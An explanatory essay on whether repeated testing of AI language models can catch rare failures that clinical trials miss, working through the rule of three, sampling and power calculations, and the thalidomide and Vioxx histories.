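# Can repeated testing of AI models find the rare failures that clinical trials miss?

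## What a test can show about failures it did not observe

In a clinical trial, researchers give volunteers a treatment and record what happens to them, including every adverse event, which is any harm to a patient during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Drug companies run trials before a drug goes on sale, and the companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) also test each new model before release. In both industries, some harms are discovered only after the public starts using the product.

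Clinical trials miss rare failures in large part because they are small. A trial usually enrols a few thousand people at most, and a doctor cannot return a patient to their state before the first dose and try again. An AI model is a file of numbers, so its developer can copy it exactly, reset it after every test and run it again as often as the computing budget allows. Users still keep finding failures that the developer's tests missed. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and the rest depends on what the developer has copied.

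### From the laboratory to the public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the usual stages of drug testing in *Step 3: Clinical Research*. After laboratory and animal research, 20 to 100 people, often healthy, take the drug for several months in phase 1, mainly so that researchers can learn how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 includes up to several hundred people with the disease and lasts from several months to two years. Phase 3 includes 300 to 3,000 people with the disease, lasts one to four years and provides most of the safety data. Many drugs do not get through all these phases. Approved drugs may be studied in several thousand more patients in phase 4, while they are already on sale.

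Regulators have agreed, through an international body called the ICH, on rough minimum numbers of people to treat when testing drugs meant to be taken for months or years against conditions that do not threaten life. The ICH guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) anticipates about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline says that trials of this size are not expected to characterise adverse events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

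Actual numbers vary a good deal around that figure. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who had received at least one dose before approval, for each of 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases. For the 29 vaccines, it was 9,772. The median across all the medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below 900 since 2017.

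When the drug then goes on sale, its exposure (the amount of use in which a harm could occur) rises sharply. The FDA acknowledges in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), its guidance to drug companies, that even after rigorous testing, some risks will appear only when tens of thousands or millions of people take the product.

A language model reaches the public faster than a drug does. Its developer first trains it with a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. Further training steers it towards answers that people judge helpful and safe. The developer then tests the model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. After release, the same file of numbers runs on many servers at once. ChatGPT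 had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* puts the latest message count disclosed by OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, at more than 2.5 billion a day. A model that took over all of that traffic would pass a billion uses on its first day.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug gives each patient the same chance p of some adverse event. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − p. If the patients' fates are independent, all n of them escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. Now suppose that n patients have taken the drug and none has had the event. A large p would make so clean a record unlikely, and statisticians by convention discard any p that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the one that solves

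(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with these outcomes occurring at a rate as high as 0.4% or 12% of operations.

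The rule of three is a good approximation even for small groups (with 20 patients it gives 15%, against an exact 14%), and it can be adapted to confidence levels other than 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of patients and α is the accepted risk of error. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the approximate limit becomes 4.6/n instead of 3/n.

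Here is what a clean record leaves possible at the sizes mentioned so far.

| Test with no event | n | Upper limit, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| One-year group in the ICH guideline | 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Median orphan medicine in the EU | 333 | 1 in 111 |
| Median ordinary medicine in the EU | 1,787 | about 1 in 600 |
| Large phase 3 trial | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median vaccine in the EU | 9,772 | about 1 in 3,300 |
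| AI test of one million prompts | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, one in twenty trials of the size in the phase 3 row will show no cases. If it harms 1 in 5,000, more than half will show none.

The limit in the last row is far lower per use, but the number of people or tasks that a failure reaches is the rate times the exposure. A rate of three in a million allows up to 3,000 failures over one billion uses, or 7,500 a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. In general, if n tests find no failures, up to about 3 × N/n failures could still occur in the next N uses, so the limit depends on the size of the test relative to the use that follows. A drug that 3,000 people took in trials and a million people took afterwards could still harm 1,000 of them. The AI test in this example is more than 300 times larger than the drug trial, but it allows three times as many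 failures because the exposure is a thousand times larger. This compares only counts, and a bad answer to one prompt is usually a much smaller matter than an injured patient. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure, which is three times the number of uses.

The 3,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the two can differ, using the example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a medical scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known rate of the old agent. If one starts instead from the belief that the new agent is probably about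 as risky as the old, and updates on the 167 patients, the best estimate is 0.022% and the upper limit 0.11%. An AI developer with good records of an earlier model's failures could reason the same way if the new model resembles the old one in the relevant respect, but that is a large assumption, since the tests are run partly to check it.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the limit in further calculations. In an experimental screening programme, one author's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the best estimate gave 5.3%, so the limit looked cautious but made the danger seem smaller. Multiplying the limit by a billion still gives a valid ceiling on the expected number of failures,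 but a planner who prepares for 3,000 failures may be preparing for far too many.

### Two assumptions

The derivation needs the trials to be independent. It also needs them to come from the population that will later be exposed.

Independence is the easier assumption to break when the model can be copied. Suppose the million test runs consist of 1,000 prompts, each run 1,000 times. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the developer has made only 1,000 independent observations, and the limit is 3 in 1,000. Over a billion uses, that allows three million failures, compared with 3,000 if every run were independent. How much rerunning a prompt on the same model adds depends on how much its answers to that prompt vary.

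If researchers draw patients at random from the people who will later take the drug, 3/n bounds the average risk among those people, even if some face more risk than others. It does not bound the risk of any particular kind of patient. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, point out that the rule also works for subgroups, with n as the number of patients in the subgroup. If 60 of the 3,000 patients are over eighty, seeing no cases among them still leaves a rate of 5% possible at that age.

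Real trials do not sample patients at random. Many exclude the patients most likely to come to harm, such as those with other illnesses or prescriptions. For that reason, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, consider it generally inappropriate to extend a trial's safety results to the wider population. For a model, the equivalent of the patient population is the input distribution, meaning the prompts and files it receives, the situations it is used in, and how often each occurs. That distribution changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, the longer they have it. Even a large sample of prompts that matched real use in spring may no longer match it in autumn.

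### Which part of the experiment gets copied

An AI model corresponds to the drug in a clinical trial, not the patient, because it is the thing being tested. Developers who copy a model therefore do not gain an endless supply of identical patients. Factories already make millions of nearly identical pills, and making more of them does not make a drug's safety any better known. Trials are short of patients, and the number of patients is the sample size.

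In this analogy, a copy of a model corresponds to a pill, and the patients correspond to the prompts, together with the users who write them and the settings in which the model works. A developer can make exact copies of a model, but drug companies have always been able to make matching pills. Running one prompt a million times is like treating one patient a million times and erasing the effects of each dose before the next. It would measure that patient's risk very precisely but show hardly anything about the risk to other patients.

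The developer does gain something from the reset, though. A drug trial needs a control group because no patient can both take the drug and not take it, but a developer can give the same prompt to the old model and the new one, with nothing else changed. Prompts are also easy to collect. And because a test in a closed setting need not hurt anyone, testers can look for the worst cases, whereas no ethics committee would let doctors recruit the patients a drug was most likely to kill.

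This argument rests on how the two experiments are designed, and the comparison is loose in places. One difference is that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, because most systems choose their words partly at random, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) stress in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. A pill has no such randomness, so a tester can learn something from rerunning the same input that they could not learn from a second pill from the same bottle.

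It is also less clear what to count in AI testing than in a clinical trial, which counts patients. A conversation of 200 messages might count as one exposure or as 200, and the rule of three gives very different limits for the two. The choice matters most for harms that build up slowly. Weidinger and colleagues single out long-running social interaction with a chatbot as a source of risks that may develop in unexpected ways.

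Nobody has a list of prompts to sample from, either. A drug has an approved use, even if doctors sometimes stray from it, and health services know roughly who has the disease. Developers deliberately leave generative systems open-ended, as Weidinger and colleagues put it, so people use them for tasks that no one foresaw. This puts the developer in a worse position than the drug company, because prompts vary more than patients do, and finding no failures in a convenient selection of them therefore proves less.

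### Four reasons for missing a harm

Under the FDA's guidance, a good safety assessment depends on quantity and quality. Quantity means enough patients, while quality covers the breadth of the populations studied, the suitability of the measurements and how analysts treat the results. A test may miss a harm because of a failure in any one of these four areas.

**The harm is too rare.** The rule of three describes this case, the only one of the four that more testing of the same kind will fix. Hammad and colleagues imagine a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, a total of 3,000 patient-years, with no liver failure. The upper limit on the rate is then 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 each year, the trials have ruled out only an increase of a hundredfold or more. A drug that made liver failure fifty times as common could easily pass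 these trials without a single case.

**The harm lies outside the sampled population.** The event may be very common among people or situations that the testers left out. The standard example is thalidomide, the sedative that damaged unborn children around 1960. A study can also end too early to observe a harm, since six months of data contain no information about the ninth month of treatment. Adding more patients of the kind already studied does not help, and the 3/n bound does not reveal the gap, because it shrinks as n grows regardless of who the patients are.

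A trial may report no cases of a harm because nobody looked for it. Loke and colleagues advise readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Trials that use checklists or active questioning find substantially more adverse events than trials that wait for patients to complain. The FDA gives the example of antidepressants. Many of them affect sexual function, but routine monitoring tends to underestimate or miss such effects unless researchers ask about them directly.

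The rule of three extends to this case. If the checks catch only a fraction s of real events, a clean record bounds s × p, so the upper limit on p is 3/(s × n). With checks that catch one event in ten, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 3,000 patients with no recorded events. If s is zero, no number of clean prompts can set a limit. Weidinger and colleagues describe an AI example in which computer code passes every test of whether it works, but the people who receive it misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. A benchmark that only runs the code cannot detect that harm, so its s is zero.

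**Researchers recorded the harm but misread it.** The rule of three doesn't apply here, because the count was never zero. This usually happens when a drug raises the rate of a disease that patients also get without it, as the painkiller Vioxx did with heart attacks. The FDA gives the example of sudden death among people who already have heart disease, which is common enough that only a comparison with untreated patients can show an increase. It contrasts this with severe liver injury, which so rarely happens by itself that a few clear cases are alarming even without a control group.

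Even with a control group, a trial can miss a harm if the same event also occurs without the drug. Suppose 1 patient in 100 would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug, the drug raises this to 1.5 in 100, and each group has 1,500 patients. Researchers should then expect about 15 heart attacks in the control group and 22 or 23 in the treated group. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in five, so a reasonable analyst might attribute it to chance even though the drug is harming 1 patient in 200. If the event never occurred naturally, finding no cases among the 1,500 treated patients would rule out a rate above 1 in 500.

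Inconsistent classification makes this worse. Hammad and colleagues note that when doctors apply the criteria for liver damage inconsistently in both groups, the random errors usually shrink the apparent difference between the groups. An AI developer runs the same risk when the people or programs grading answers use different definitions of failure, or when a model's bad answers resemble the ordinary mistakes every earlier model made.

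## Thalidomide: a frequent harm in patients nobody had studied

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in November 1957 as a sedative called Contergan. Its manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, advertised it as completely harmless. A fatal overdose seemed almost impossible, unlike with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time.

*The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) describes the experiments behind that claim, none of which used pregnant animals. Grünenthal's researchers gave mice more than 5,000 mg of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight without killing them, whereas 300 mg/kg of the barbiturate phenobarbitone killed half the mice in a test group. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also appeared to tolerate smaller doses of thalidomide for 30 days.

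The evidence from people was thinner. A clinician named Jung reported on 300 patients, without a placebo group and without saying how long they had taken the drug. More trials followed before the launch, but none was double-blind, a design in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug. Markiewicz, Stirling and colleagues (2023) overstate the gap in *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy* when they write that nobody screened the drug in humans before approval, since Jung had reported on his patients. Still, neither account records any study of pregnant women before the launch.

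Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the day. Botting disagrees, citing Berger's 1954 description of meprobamate, another sedative. Berger fed the drug to rats for twelve weeks, mated them and examined their newborn pups, so a way to look for this kind of harm already existed.

### How the drug reached pregnant women

Companies eventually sold thalidomide in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). West Germans alone were taking a million doses a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

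Doctors soon found that thalidomide also relieved nausea. According to the NEH, the US government's humanities endowment, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, gave it to a patient whose vomiting then stopped. He made it his usual remedy for morning sickness, and in May 1961 he wrote to the distributor, Distillers, to praise it. Distributors also gave doctors free samples to pass on to women with morning sickness. Nausea can start around the fourth week of pregnancy and often lasts until the twelfth, so women were taking the drug in the weeks when an embryo's organs form.

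### Seventeen days

The embryo is most vulnerable to thalidomide between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation. Much of the evidence for those dates comes from a 1965 paper by Edelgard Nowack, included in *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014). Nowack had 945 records of malformed children whose mothers said they had taken thalidomide, and kept the 82 with good evidence of when the mothers took it. For each type of defect, she looked for the span of days in which all or nearly all the mothers had taken the drug. She counted days from the last menstrual period, roughly 14 days before fertilisation.

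| Defect | Cases | Days after last period | Approximate days after fertilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing outer ears | 14 | 34–38 | 20–24 |
| Missing arms | 10 | 38–43 | 24–29 |
| Severely shortened arms | 37 | 38–49 | 24–35 |
| Missing legs | 3 | 41–45 | 27–31 |
| Thumbs with three segments | 3 | 46–50 | 32–36 |

Organs begin to form a few days apart, and the drug damages whichever ones are at a sensitive stage when it reaches the embryo. Earlier exposure usually does worse damage. The dates in the table are less exact than they look, because they depend on memories, prescriptions and an assumed day of conception. One hospital's notes listed two tablets for a woman who remembered taking one almost every night of a ten-day stay.

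*Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) reports that a single 50 mg tablet was enough to cause birth defects. The mother might notice only some drowsiness.

### A sample of zero

The usual estimate is that thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 children worldwide. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts about 5,000 of them in West Germany. Nobody knows the true total. Some embryos died before birth, and Vargesson puts the death rate among severely affected babies as high as 40%. Doctors also based their diagnostic criteria on the worst cases, which left out children with milder damage.

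The risk to an embryo exposed during the sensitive period is just as uncertain. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* puts it at 10% to 50%, and explains that nobody could count the exposed children who were healthy. Nowack's records include only children with malformations, so they can't be used to calculate the risk. Vargesson cites reports of harm in up to 50% of pregnancies after one tablet, and mentions researchers who would be surprised if any exposed embryo escaped unharmed. McBride observed severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug during pregnancy, but that figure was not limited to the sensitive period.

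Even by the lowest of these estimates, the harm was very common. If the risk is 10%, the chance that n exposed pregnancies are all unharmed is 0.9^n, which drops below 5% at n = 29. If the risk is 20%, the chance drops below 5% at 14 pregnancies, and if it is 50%, at five. Anyone who had carefully followed up 29 women exposed to thalidomide in those 17 days would very probably have found at least one damaged child.

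If a trial of 3,000 patients records no serious adverse events, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only for people like those in the trial. If none of the patients were in early pregnancy, n is zero for embryos in the sensitive period. Since (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for every value of p, the trial was certain to record no malformations, even if the drug caused malformations in every exposed embryo. Enrolling 30,000 patients of the same kind would still leave n at zero. Similarly, an AI developer who tests only short exchanges has a sample of zero for conversations that run to hundreds of messages.

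### Three babies in five weeks

The first known victim was the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had taken samples home to his pregnant wife. As Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts, she was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, almost a year before the launch. German doctors began describing isolated cases of malformed limbs in 1959, and by early 1961 they recognized an epidemic.

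Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, was sure that the birth defects had a single cause. Botting says that when he asked one family about drugs taken during the pregnancy, they listed ten but not Contergan. Another paediatrician, Weicker, found Contergan in five of 20 case histories in August 1961. He dropped the idea that it was the cause because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births. In November, Lenz visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken it. According to Sydney University Press, he eventually established that 41 of 46 mothers had. He warned Grünenthal in writing on 16 November.

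McBride suspected thalidomide after far fewer cases. On 4 May 1961 he delivered a baby with severely shortened arms, the first he had seen at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. A second followed 20 days later and a third on 8 June. The only drug in all three mothers' notes was Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide. Within a week he had persuaded the hospital to stop using it, though his warning did not reach Distillers' London office until 21 November. The companies withdrew the drug in Germany and Britain that month.

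Three cases were enough for McBride to notice because he would normally have expected none. *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect* (Vandenbroucke, James Lind Library) attributes the discovery to how striking and nearly unheard-of the defect was. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* (Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues, 2011) reports that about 2 in 10,000 newborns in Brazilian hospitals between 1982 and 1999 had limb defects of the kinds thalidomide causes, whatever the cause. Using that rate as a rough baseline, we would expect fewer than 0.1 cases among the 400 or so births at McBride's hospital in those five weeks. If the drug had instead added three cases of an illness that affects one newborn in 20, he would have seen about 23 cases where he expected 20, and would have had no reason to open the files.

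Thalidomide also caused a more common kind of harm. It ends the pregnancy if a woman takes it early enough. Miscarriages often happen without any drug, sometimes before a woman knows she is pregnant, so no one has worked out how many thalidomide caused.

Even with such an unusual defect, some experts took a long time to accept the link. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on birth defects, still had doubts, because some mothers who took the drug had healthy children and some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it. The mothers with healthy children had often taken it after the sensitive period, and some of those who said they had never taken it had swallowed it in mixtures not labelled as containing it. The end of the epidemic after the drug's withdrawal convinced Warkany. The geographic distribution of cases also supported the link. West Germany had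 thousands of cases and East Germany none, while Canada had over 150 and the United States very few.

### The American refusal

The United States had so few cases largely because of Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA in August 1960. She describes the episode in an FDA oral history. The American company Merrell applied that September to sell thalidomide, and her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, approval was automatic. Kelsey thought many of the reports from Merrell's doctors were more like testimonials than studies, and she kept sending the application back.

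Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about four patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for 18 months or more. Botting counts at least 1,300 such cases by the end of May 1961. Grünenthal's 30-day animal tests were far too short to reveal much about this harm. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might also harm an unborn child, who could be exposed for up to nine months. She asked what Merrell knew about its use in pregnancy. The company had one study, in late pregnancy, and was unwilling to do another, though it offered to print a warning on the label.

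Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, argued that so many people had used the drug that any problem in pregnancy would already be known. By then thousands of European women had taken it and their doctors were seeing the damaged children, but almost nobody had linked the damage to the drug. Kelsey's objection was that there was no evidence the drug was safe in pregnancy. She did not foresee missing limbs, and says the news from Germany surprised her.

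Meanwhile Merrell had handed out the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to an estimated 20,000 patients. The company had told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. FDA staff visited the doctors in 1962, after the withdrawal. Their inquiries, together with birth statistics, linked ten malformed children to these supplies and at least seven more to tablets from abroad. Ten cases among 20,000 patients is a rate of 1 in 2,000, which makes the harm look rare because most of those patients were never at risk of it. The group was more than six times the size of a large phase 3 trial and included pregnant women, but it produced no warning because hardly anyone was recording what happened to the patients.

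In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which had been stalled for years. These and the 1963 regulations required companies to show the FDA their animal data and trial plans before giving a new drug to anyone. Companies also had to name every doctor involved, report alarming side effects immediately and make sure patients consented. Many of the American women given thalidomide had not known it was experimental.

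### Why the rodents misled

Grünenthal's mice survived such huge doses partly because little of the drug entered their blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the researchers never measured how much the animals had absorbed. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, raised the possibility of poor absorption in 1960. He later tested a finely ground version in sugar solution, like the syrup Grünenthal sold for children, and found it highly toxic to mice.

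After the withdrawal, Somers gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits, and by April 1962 he had reported offspring with shortened front legs. Grünenthal had given the drug to rabbits in 1956, but not to pregnant ones.

Tests in pregnant rats might not have shown the harm clearly. Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues cite a finding that rats had no limb defects even at 4,000 mg/kg. Botting points to 1962 reports of malformed rats, but adds that the embryos more often died and the mother's body reabsorbed them. Rats also tend to eat deformed newborns, so a researcher who didn't check the cage until the morning after the birth could easily have recorded a healthy litter.

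Biologists can explain some of this resistance. Thalidomide attaches to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, and changes which proteins are marked. Rodent cereblon differs from the human version at a position that influences this effect. When researchers bred mice with that position changed to match the human protein, thalidomide killed some of their fetuses but still did not deform limbs. Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues therefore regard the resistance as unexplained.

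Testing more mice would not have fixed any of these problems. Applying a finding of no harm in mice to people requires separate evidence that the drug reaches the same tissues in both and that those tissues respond in the same way. Prompts that a developer's staff write to imitate users are a substitute for real users' prompts, as mice are for people.

Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963. The committee expected companies to test each drug at three doses in two species of pregnant animals, rabbits and either mice or rats, and to count reabsorbed embryos as well as deformed ones. Regulators also began post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analyzing reports and records of harm after a product is on sale. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, for example, lets doctors report suspected side effects.

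Botting has no doubt that the new animal tests would have caught thalidomide. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* disagrees, arguing that any drug will damage embryos if given to the right animal at the right time, so even today's full set of animal results would not have informed the decision to release thalidomide. That is a reasonable objection to using rabbits to predict what will happen in people. But Grünenthal was selling the drug as completely harmless, and doctors relied on that claim when they gave it to women in early pregnancy. One litter of deformed rabbits would have been a good reason to stop until someone had followed up the first few dozen women who had taken it.

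## Vioxx: a raised rate of a common disease

People with arthritis may need painkillers for years, and older ones such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to relieve pain with less of that damage. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022). In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial in which patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen. Its label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

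Before thalidomide went on sale, nobody had studied the people it would harm. By the middle of 2000, researchers had counted the heart attacks in a randomised trial of Vioxx, but they then disagreed for four years about what the count meant.

### A trial without a placebo

The body makes two forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX). COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, stick together. COX-2 is active in inflamed tissue. Most older painkillers block both forms, while rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2.

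Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether rofecoxib harmed the stomach less than naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis were randomly assigned to one of the two drugs. The 4,047 in the rofecoxib group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, there were 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 4.5 with naproxen. But 0.4% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. In each group, 0.2% of patients died from cardiovascular causes.

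Bombardier and colleagues presented the difference as a reduction in heart attacks in the naproxen group. Aspirin helps prevent heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, and naproxen blocks COX-1 too. The researchers had considered this possibility before they saw the results, when they designed the trial, so they had independent committees review the cardiovascular events.

A second explanation fitted the same numbers. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues point out in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005) that COX-2 is the body's main source of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clotting. A drug that blocks COX-2 but not COX-1 could therefore make clots more likely.

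A placebo group would have helped to separate the two explanations. If untreated patients had heart attacks as often as the rofecoxib group, naproxen was preventing heart attacks. If they had them as rarely as the naproxen group, rofecoxib was causing about three-quarters of the heart attacks among the people who took it. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) calls VIGOR's result inconclusive because the trial had no placebo group. Merck would have struggled to justify including one, because the trial admitted only patients whom doctors expected to need this kind of painkiller for at least a year.

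The naproxen hypothesis had a sound mechanism, but it required an implausibly large effect. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen had to be preventing about three in four heart attacks, much more than aspirin does. Pooled observational studies later put naproxen's protective effect at about 14%. Bresalier and colleagues also cite an analysis that found naproxen was unlikely to explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two drugs.

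### The omitted heart attacks

In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published VIGOR, announced that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, recalculated the results:

| Patients | Heart attacks, rofecoxib | Heart attacks, naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
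|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) |
| All, with the three added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| No medical reason for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) |
| No medical reason for aspirin, with the three added | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

The additions explain why some later accounts give the rofecoxib rate as 0.5% instead of 0.4%.

The lower two rows affected how doctors read the trial. About 4% of the patients were not taking low-dose aspirin even though their history, such as angina or an earlier heart attack, called for it. These patients had 38% of the published heart attacks. Among everyone else the difference was not statistically significant, which suggested that the problem lay with a few high-risk patients who should have been on aspirin. All three omitted heart attacks were in patients outside that group, and Curfman and colleagues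 call the contrast between the two groups misleading.

They also cite a memorandum of 5 July 2000 that lawyers obtained by subpoena. It shows that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Other cardiovascular data had disappeared from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR investigator from outside Merck, defended the article in an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's safety board had set a separate cut-off date for cardiovascular events, and that researchers must not change such rules once a trial has started. He added that the investigators outside Merck heard about the extra cases only after publication, that the deleted table had been empty, and that the three heart attacks had been public since February 2001. He considered a fourfold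 and a fivefold risk practically the same. The editors replied that researchers must report all relevant data on risk in a safety study, whether or not they anticipated it.

Schnitzer is right that the three cases barely change the overall result, and that a fixed cut-off date prevents researchers from stopping the count when it suits them. But researchers can still mention later cases in a sentence. The larger problem was already in the published version, which presented a fourfold difference in heart attacks as a benefit of the older drug.

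Merck faced similar complaints about another Vioxx trial, Advantage. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, writes that the published paper on the trial omitted some participants' deaths. He quotes its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck designed and ran the trial, wrote the first draft and then sent it to him to edit.

### How many patients it takes to detect a doubling

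The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Suppose a fraction p₁ of the control group and p₂ of the treated group will have the event. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the two groups' results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect.

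If a drug doubles a risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 patients per group. If it doubles a risk from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

To detect a doubling of a small rate p, the formula gives roughly 23.5/p patients per group, or 47/p in total. If the event never happened without the drug, and the drug caused it at rate p, the rule of three gives a 95% chance of at least one case among 3/p treated patients. A background rate equal to the rate the drug adds therefore makes the necessary trial about 16 times larger. A smaller proportional increase is much harder to detect. Finding a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 patients per group.

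A trial sized to detect a doubling of risk should record about 70 events whatever the value of p, with 23 in the control group and 47 in the treated group. VIGOR recorded 24 heart attacks, including the omitted ones, and got a clear result only because the ratio between the groups was far above two. If Vioxx had doubled a risk of 0.1%, the investigators would have expected about eight heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the control group, and would have had at most a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference.

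An AI developer can easily run 23,500 prompts through an old model and a new one. Copying a model therefore helps most with this kind of harm, as long as the prompts are drawn independently from real use and the grading is consistent.

### The placebo-controlled trial

Merck's APPROVe trial tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop growths in the bowel from coming back. Its patients did not need long-term painkillers, so about half of them could take a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues report that 1,287 patients received 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 received the placebo. An outside committee checked each suspected heart attack, stroke or other clotting event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

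| Period | Rofecoxib: events (per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: events (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |
| First 18 months | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Second 18 months | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

Rofecoxib had nearly doubled the rate, and naproxen could not explain the difference. The trial had about a third as many patients as VIGOR, but it followed them for longer and counted more kinds of event. It recorded 72 events, close to the 70 needed to detect a doubling. Bresalier and colleagues stopped the trial two months early, on the day Merck withdrew the drug.

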